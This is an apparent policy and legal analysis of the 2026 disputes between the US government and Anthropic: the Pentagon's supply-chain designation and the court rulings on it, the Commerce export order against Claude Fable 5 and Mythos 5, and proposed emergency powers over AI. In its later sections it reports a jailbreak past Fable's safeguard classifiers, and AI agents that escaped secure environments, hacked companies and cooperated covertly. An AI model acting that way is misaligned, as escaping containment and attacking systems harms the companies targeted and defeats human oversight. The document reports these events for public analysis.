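Michael wrote the Pentagon's justification on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the designation. His four-page memo is the only analysis behind it. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also complained that the company wanted an "approval role" in operations, had questioned the use of its technology, and had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

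The most alarming claim was wrong, because Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a version of Claude once the Pentagon or its contractor has installed it. The government eventually stopped disputing this. The "approval role" was an offer Anthropic made in December to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called during an operation. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he had no objection to its use of Claude in the operation the executive had asked about.

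Anthropic had no chance to answer these claims before the designation. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received notice on 4 March but did not receive the written determination until 19 March. By then it had been in litigation for ten days. In a sworn statement of 17 March, Michael repeated the warning that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, but his next statement, a week later, discussed only the risk that it might build something unwelcome into a future version. A meeting with the company's engineers could probably have settled the claim about interference in an afternoon.

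Michael also kept negotiating. On the morning of 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security, he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Negotiators often exaggerate how close they are, and the two sides never agreed. Still, the email is hard to reconcile with the idea that the department could not spare a week to hear the company's side.

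### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. 4713, from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | The same sort of sabotage, but also extracting data or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" a product |
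| What the agency may do | Exclude a supplier from the military's national security systems | Exclude a supplier from an agency's information technology, including through subcontracts |
| Notice to the company beforehand | The statute doesn't require it, but the Constitution may | Required, with a chance to respond, unless the agency head finds that an urgent national security interest calls for immediate action |
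| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | The D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: Judge Lin blocked the measures | 8 April: the court let the designation stand during the case |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Both laws require the agency head to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. In urgent cases, the 2018 law lets the agency head "temporarily delay" notice, but notice and a chance to respond must follow as soon as practicable after the emergency is dealt with. The law sets no limit in days on the delay. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls the 2018 law rarely used and contrasts it with the ordinary ways of ending a government contract.

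Lin heard the wider case, which covered the social media posts and the designation under the 2010 law. Her order of 26 March, 27 days after the president's, suspended all of the measures. According to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, the administration then removed the labels at issue in her case and cleared the way for government employees and contractors to keep using Claude. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all dealings with the company. Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps in making the designation: the risk assessment had not come from the under secretary for intelligence, and the file did not discuss less intrusive measures. She said repeatedly that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

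Lin asked what harm would have come from delaying action to hear Anthropic first. The government can freeze a suspected terrorist group's assets without warning because the money would otherwise disappear. Claude posed no comparable problem, since the versions already in use could not change and the Pentagon tested each new version and decided when to install it. If the department was worried about a future version, it could wait before installing it. She concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process.

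Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for an emergency stay, which would have suspended the designation until the court decided the case. The three judges refused on 8 April. They weighed financial harm to one company against judicial management of the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But they sped up the case and heard it on 19 May.

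Two of the three judges ruled for the government in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began with Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. He wrote that such restrictions had more than once stopped government users from doing what they wanted, and that the question about the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as intended. He reasoned that a company "manipulates" a product when it shapes it to deny some of its functions, even with good motives, so the 2018 law applies. In the passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority adds that the absence of a remote off switch doesn't settle the matter, because the military will need new versions and Anthropic trains those too.

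Lin had considered similar evidence and found it thin. One example was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some requests in 2025. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, not the government one, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The government also offered Lin no evidence that its own tests would miss a hidden restriction. Her reasoning seems stronger if the danger is secret tampering. The majority's reasoning is stronger if the danger is that a supplier's values end up in the product, but that danger exists with every developer that trains its models to refuse anything.

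### Was notice afterward good enough?

Anthropic argued in the D.C. Circuit that Hegseth had used the exception for urgent cases without justifying it. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the opinion, the majority held that any such error was harmless. The Pentagon sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his mind. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge", it could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The majority also held that the need to act quickly made it constitutional to give notice and a fair chance to respond afterwards, so long as they came promptly.

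A hearing before the designation would probably have differed from the June reconsideration. By June, three months after the designation, Hegseth had told the public that his decision was final and was defending it in two courts, so he had strong reasons not to reverse himself. If his refusal proved that an earlier hearing would have been useless, agency heads could skip hearings more safely by committing themselves more publicly. Lin thought Hegseth might have decided differently with better information, despite the government's evident commitment to its course.

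The D.C. Circuit had been stricter with the government five weeks earlier. In a case brought by Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", it required notice and a chance to rebut the unclassified evidence before a designation, unless the government could show a particular need for speed. Lin relied heavily on that decision and saw no principled difference between Hesai's position and Anthropic's. The majority's best answer is that the Pentagon was relying on Claude during a military conflict. But the department gave itself up to 180 days to remove the software, so it could have used at least some of that time for a hearing.

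The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. She pointed to Hegseth's attack on its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and to Michael's complaints about the press, and noted that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future model whatever contract it signed, which implies that accepting the terms by 5 p.m. would not have removed the danger. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for speech such as its support for AI regulation.

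The rulings conflict partly because the courts were reviewing different actions. A department might exclude any supplier that rejected its terms from military systems, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Ordering every civilian agency to drop Claude, and barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, looks much more like punishment. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, still thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a vital system. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, and he filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

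### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by President George H. W. Bush, had called Hegseth's action "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, Law & Crime reported. Her September dissent depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law. Because the law lists the word alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as covering only acts meant to deceive and subvert. She reasoned that a supplier that openly states its limits and keeps to them does neither. She added that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

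An obvious objection to her argument is that Congress used broader language in 2018 than in 2010, presumably for a reason. "Any person" clearly covers American companies with no foreign ties, but it doesn't follow that Congress meant "manipulate" to include a contract restriction that both sides had signed. The majority's reading would also cover many suppliers, since most software limits what its users can do. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a related complaint on behalf of technology companies, that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a risk. CCIA had joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

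On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes its four arguments, which concern the statute, the missing notice, due process and free speech. Anthropic argues that Hegseth invoked urgency "in a single conclusory sentence", and that the ruling gives an American contractor less protection than courts have given groups the government calls foreign terrorists. The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March order is on hold in another appeals court until the D.C. Circuit case ends.

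In March Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced a bill to write limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law for the whole Pentagon. The bill would settle the underlying argument by law instead of in contract negotiations, but it would leave the exception for urgent cases as it is. Congress could also make a small change to the 2018 law. It could require the agency head to explain what would go wrong during a short delay, set a maximum number of days before the company gets a hearing, and give the hearing to someone other than the official who made the decision.

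### What the deadline changed

| Fact | The Pentagon and Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The Pentagon's demand, from the fall of 2025, for "all lawful uses" of Claude; then the ultimatum of 24 February 2026 |
| Clock-setter | Hegseth, though Trump acted before the deadline passed |
| Days available | Three from the ultimatum to the president's order; seven to the formal designation |
| Objections heard before or after the act | On the contract terms, before; on the claim that Anthropic was a security risk, after |
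| Who had gained when the window closed | The executive, which had shown it could exclude a supplier within days; OpenAI, which signed a contract the same day |
| What survived later review | The designation under the 2018 law, with a rehearing request pending; Lin set aside the one under the 2010 law and ruled against most of the agencies that had obeyed the president's order |

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during months of private talks, but the deadline produced no further concessions in the last three days. Companies naturally make the easy concessions first, so the ones left by the time of the ultimatum were harder to make. The public threat added to the difficulty, because accepting the clause would then have signaled to customers and staff that Anthropic would abandon its principles when somebody threatened its revenue. Anthropic's position was that giving up the limits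 would erode its founding purpose.

The deadline constrained Hegseth too. Once he had set it and named a penalty, he had to carry out the threat or back down in front of every other supplier. The Pentagon lost a system that Hegseth himself had praised, and had to remove it from its networks. However, it gained leverage over other suppliers. If the September ruling stands, companies negotiating with the Pentagon will know that it can exclude them on the basis of a few pages and hear their objections later. Trade associations told Lin that their members already feared the same treatment.

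The financial damage is harder to judge, because Lin's injunction interrupted it. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 percent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government cited news reports of the company's growth that spring, but Lin gave them little weight because her order had already suspended most of the measures.

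Other parts of the government soon wanted Anthropic's technology again. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding software flaws, and Amodei had what Anthropic called productive talks at the White House. News outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. Relations worsened again in June, when the administration issued an export order against two of Anthropic's models.

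The dispute seems to have won Anthropic some public support. Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free downloads that weekend, though people may have downloaded it more out of curiosity than agreement. The fifteen outside briefs that backed the company in the D.C. Circuit are better evidence of how widely the government's methods alarmed people. They came from groups including retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities. Many of these groups objected mainly to how the government had treated a contractor, so their support doesn't necessarily mean they shared Anthropic's view of autonomous weapons.

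The result was worse for safety advocates than Anthropic's record in court suggests. Even Lin's ruling protects only Anthropic's right to argue for its two limits, not the limits themselves. The Pentagon can buy from developers that accept its clause, and nobody has asked a court to decide whether the Pentagon should use AI for the purposes Anthropic refused to allow.

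## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's supply chain designation in court when the Commerce Department acted against it with even less warning. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. That night Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide. Lutnick withdrew the restrictions 18 days later, after private talks.

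Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same system with different safeguards. Anthropic rates the system above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to selected organizations that defend computer networks, through a program called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was the version for the public. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that appear to ask for help with a cyberattack.

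### An executive order without licensing

Officials had been working on a policy for such models since April, when Anthropic announced what an earlier version of Mythos could do. President Trump planned to sign an executive order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly because technology executives objected. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the order he signed on 2 June as narrower.

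In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which are models with advanced hacking abilities. The NSA's director would use classified tests to decide which models counted. A developer could give officials access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

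Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Critics later quoted this against the administration, but it limits only how officials may read that section, and another clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers. Commerce could therefore still look for authority elsewhere in the law, and it did so ten days after the order.

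### Three days on the market

Anthropic released both models on 9 June, more than seven weeks before the framework was due. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had already let the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spend thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. So one part of the government had examined the model before another part ordered restrictions on it.

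The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Accounts of what happened next differ. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and the company refused. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* also reports that officials tried to get the release paused before they sent the letter, but Anthropic says nobody told it why.

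Lutnick's letter included no reason for the restrictions, and by the end of that day the government had given Anthropic only spoken evidence. The company had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and it called the dispute a misunderstanding.

### How a rule about foreigners reached everyone

Bloomberg obtained the letter, and News Times reprinted its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered a customer in Toronto, a French engineer working in Texas, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company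 disobeyed.

The requirement applied immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality as they used the models. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners living in the United States, so the only safe way to comply was to block everyone. The programmer Simon Willison wrote a script that called Fable about once a minute. He recorded in a post about the company's announcement, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), that his access ended at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

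With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have built a nationality check and kept serving its American customers. Building one would not have been quick. OpenAI, for example, took until late September 2023 to choose a company to check Italian users' ages. But the lack of any notice turned a ban on foreigners into a ban on everyone. This may have suited the government, which, by Sacks's account, had already asked for the model to be withdrawn.

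Nationality also had little to do with the reported danger, since an American criminal could exploit a weakness in Fable's safeguards as easily as a foreign criminal could. Lutnick's order applied to foreigners because export law does, and no law let Commerce recall an unsafe model. Officials in a hurry had used existing drafts in earlier cases, but here they used an existing legal power, which determined whom the order covered.

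### Why no hearing came first

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It can publish a rule and invite comments, or it can privately notify one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for certain transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing broader restrictions.

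Secrecy makes sense when the export is a shipment of chips, because an exporter who hears about a coming rule may ship early. The procedure is also quick inside the government. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not been reviewed by other departments and did not need to be. An ordinary application for an export license goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, so more departments may have to review one sale of machine parts than reviewed the order that took Fable offline.

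The argument for acting without a hearing was stronger here than in the Pentagon's case. The versions of Claude that the military had installed could not change, but Fable was running on Anthropic's servers and anyone could subscribe to it. If the weakness was serious, attackers could have used it during a hearing. But officials had already contacted Anthropic about pausing the model, so they could have shown its engineers the evidence then. Even if they had to act within hours, they could have promised a hearing within days or put an end date on the order. Instead, Lutnick made the requirement last "until further notice".

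### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither obviously allows a ban covering every foreigner, and Mayer Brown calls that use of them unprecedented.

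The harder question is whether a person who types a question into Fable and reads the answer has received an export. The user never gets the model's weights, the numbers that would let someone else run it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that giving foreigners remote use of software was not an export unless the companies also transferred the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. Apple made much the same argument in 2016, when the FBI claimed a power that Congress had debated but not granted.

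Rozenshtein thought the government's position was at least plausible, and stronger than its case for the supply chain designation. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so some of the model's answers might qualify, such as those that would help an attacker. *Harvard Law Review*'s "Is Access to Fable an Export?" objects that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help to make. Commerce might also argue that foreign companies can extract a model's abilities without its weights by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained of distillation by Chinese labs. The essay replies that BIS has not treated the mere possibility of extracting technology as a release of it.

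On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order. Commerce withdrew the restrictions a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. The government thus avoided a ruling on a new and doubtful legal theory, as it had when it dropped its case against Apple.

### What each side gave up

On Monday 15 June, Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, with Lutnick joining by telephone from a summit in France, but they did not reach an agreement. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to approved American organizations, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for that model. Fable stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards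 than Fable, but its users had passed a check, so Anthropic relied less on software to keep attackers out.

Lutnick lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's side of the settlement. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

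Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff to help test both. It will tell the government quickly about serious weaknesses in its safeguards and supply computing power for official research. Some of this continued work that had begun nearly two years earlier. Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw, records a commitment to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and "future models", although the dispute had started over one weakness in one product.

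The government gave up the license requirement and little else. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose it if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and he did not concede that the order had been excessive. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that he wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, a much broader aim than repairing a safeguard. Anthropic got its products back when it needed them, having filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier.

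### Was the danger serious?

Sacks called the weakness grave and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler told the House committee that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. He said the technical assessment was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

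Anthropic tested several weaker models, including one of its smallest, and said they could produce what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable. It also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, and the government has published no evidence to compare them with. But if CAISI did think highly of the old safeguards, the problem behind the order was much smaller than Sacks described.

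The disagreement was also about what should count as dangerous. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards. Officials could ask whether a model gives an attacker anything he could not get elsewhere, or only whether it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's tests matter a great deal under the first standard and hardly at all under the second. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the second too easily, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. But nearly every advanced model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so Commerce could use the second standard to justify restricting almost any of them. Lutnick did not say which standard he was using, and other developers couldn't tell whether their own models were at risk.

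Some critics suspected the government was punishing Anthropic again. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from its rivals. But on 26 June OpenAI announced it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. This makes revenge a less convincing explanation than it was in the Pentagon dispute, where a judge found evidence of it.

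The government may also have had a reason it did not announce, though this is a guess based on one source. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. That fear would be consistent with the law Lutnick cited, which concerns foreign military intelligence, and would explain why he restricted Mythos 5 as well, even though Amazon's report concerned Fable.

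More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected publicly that the ban was holding back people who defend computer systems. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that export controls work only where goods pass through physical checkpoints. War on the Rocks, a national security website, published an article warning that unpredictable shutdowns would push developers toward Chinese models. The article argued that the voluntary approach had just failed and called for a standing regulator of the kind Trump's June order had ruled out. Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process set by statute. Amodei had proposed such a power, with protections against arbitrary decisions, days before the letter arrived.

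### From one letter to a framework

The letter's effect can be seen in OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6. The company had shown officials the model before launch and agreed to limit the release at their request, without any order. Chief executive Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. A few days later CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the government had begun choosing which organizations got new models early, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided for themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

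Kessler was more direct in the House hearing that month. Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. So a company could decline to take part, but it would risk receiving a letter like the one sent to Anthropic.

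The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by then the big companies had read it and open-source developers had largely been left out. Groups from both left and right were asking the White House to publish it.

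This gives established firms an advantage of the kind Culpepper found in quiet politics, where insiders write the details. A company that knows the threshold for a "covered" model can plan its tests and launch date around it, while a smaller developer has to guess. The list of abilities that worry the NSA might reasonably stay secret, because it would tell attackers what to look for. The reason for keeping the deadlines, each agency's duties and the appeals process secret is less clear.

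In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". He asked which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. He had made the argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by his employer, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposes much of what the administration does. There he accepted that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos too. His main worry was secrecy, since a president could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's without anyone outside knowing why.

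### The December request

By the autumn, the NSA's concern had moved from what released models could do to what the labs were discovering with unreleased ones. In early December, The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. According to a summary of the report in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. The labs had not broken the encryption in everyday use, but they had made unpublished advances that brought the possibility closer.

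VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article of 6 December, compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". According to the article's text, as reposted by the LessWrong user interstice (2026), the private talks took place in the summer, and Google, to a lesser extent, was among the companies that had warned the government. Officials feared that China might steal the work. The same text reports that the NSA had also privately "rejected or pulled back" some advanced models. If that is accurate, it is the strongest evidence that the voluntary framework had become a system of permits.

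The labs had privately told officials that they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, according to the text interstice reposted. By 4 December, neither the NSA nor either company had publicly confirmed or denied the request for a pause, Faisal reported. VandeHei wrote two days later that it was unclear whether all the labs had stopped the work.

This dispute moved much more slowly than the one in June. The companies brought the problem to the government and had months to discuss it. No order has forced either company to stop anything. But nobody outside the government and the labs took part. Banks, hospitals and independent cryptographers depend on the same encryption, and they learned of the talks from a leak. Kennedy's advisers in 1962 also had extra days and spent them deliberating among themselves.

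### Did the emergency end?

| Fact | The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Amazon researchers' report of a way past Fable 5's safeguards |
| Clock-setter | The Commerce Department, which made the order effective at once |
| Days available | Three from the release to the order, and none after it; the controls lasted 18 days |
| Objections heard before or after the act | After, in private talks between the company and officials |
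| Who had gained when the window closed | The executive, which showed that it could take a model off the market by letter |
| What survived later review | The controls ended without a reported court ruling; Anthropic's commitments and the power to reimpose the license remained |

The license requirement ended on 30 June, but several of its effects have lasted. Anthropic's promises cover its future models, OpenAI held back a release two weeks after the letter, and Kessler cited the government's tools as a reason for other companies to cooperate. The executive gained power without a legislative vote, so there is no new statute that a sunset clause could end. That gain also did not depend on the legal theory being right, because no company had to test it.

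Work on the framework began before the June emergency. Trump had ordered one ten days before the letter, and Anthropic said it had been working with officials on the approach since April. Some kind of early testing would probably have become normal without any shutdown. But the 12 June letter made it riskier for a developer to ignore the government's requests, because it could now lose a product overnight rather than just damage its relations with officials.

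Safety advocates also gained something, since officials now examine the strongest American models earlier than before. But the executive branch alone decides how strict the tests are, and it can relax them as quietly as it tightened them. Because the tests are not public, a developer that fails them has no published standard to challenge, and a campaigner who suspects they are too weak cannot read them.

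## Proposed emergency powers over AI in late 2026

The Commerce Department used export law against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because no statute let officials recall an unsafe AI model. By early December there were six proposals for such a power, none of which had become law: three bills in Congress, a set of recommendations from California's governor, and two proposals from Anthropic.

Most of the proposals followed a summer of alarming news. In July, AI agents running internally at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models for other developers. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction,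 and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge in public attention.

If alarm helps safety advocates, it should have helped them here. The harm was sudden and public, as in Birkland's focusing events, and the advocates had already spent years organizing.

### Four months of alarm, no federal law

Members of Congress reacted within weeks. In early August, lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy while the White House worked out confidential measures with the companies (Tucker 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Three days later, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress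 Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Members had already introduced dozens of bills (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared a committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Schiff introduced his own bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, 81 days after he had called for urgency.

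Anthropic began disclosing its own models' break-ins on 30 July. By 4 December, 127 days later, Congress had passed no law in response. That is not long for Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act seventeen months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. But it passed the TikTok law in 50 days with no accident to prompt it. The TikTok law's sponsors had a text ready and a must-pass bill to attach it to, and AI safety advocates had neither in September. In a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund set out its minimum demands. These were binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further, and they did not include an emergency power to halt models.

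The alarm changed what legislators were willing to propose. The FRONTIER Act began as a House draft in June, before the disclosures, and would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought it did too little. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, and its sponsors wanted uniform national rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte is not a sponsor of that version, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the two are still talking. The revised bill is closer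 to what advocates wanted but may be harder to pass.

Any bill this Congress hasn't passed will die when it ends on 3 January 2027. Schiff's bill is therefore mostly a draft for the next Congress, which Democrats will control. The current bills could still matter a good deal, because legislators looking for a text after the next incident will have several to draw on.

Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has already told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The requirement gives the coalition something close to the mandatory evaluations it wanted, and much sooner, but a later administration could drop it without a vote.

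Alarm had its clearest effect on Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who in 2024 had vetoed a bill requiring developers to be able to shut their models down. On 18 September, Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom had revived the idea in an executive order. Newsom also told agencies to speed up the implementation of two laws he had recently signed, one on independent organizations that verify AI systems and one on a register of AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, so advocates did have drafts ready on these subjects.

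| Fact | Proposed emergency powers over AI |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Disclosures in July and August 2026 that AI agents had broken into companies |
| Clock-setter | In Congress, nobody until its term ends; in California, Newsom, who gave a working group two months |
| Days available | At least 127 by 4 December, with the window still open |
| Objections heard before or after the act | Before, through letters, published drafts and committee work |
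| Who had gained so far | Safety advocates, in the content of the drafts; the executive, in power it could use at once |
| What survived later review | Nothing to review yet |

### Who has to wait

The proposals differ most in who is worse off when the government takes longer to decide. Under the MONITOR Act, it would be the developer. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. An unapproved model stays off the market without anyone having to declare an emergency.

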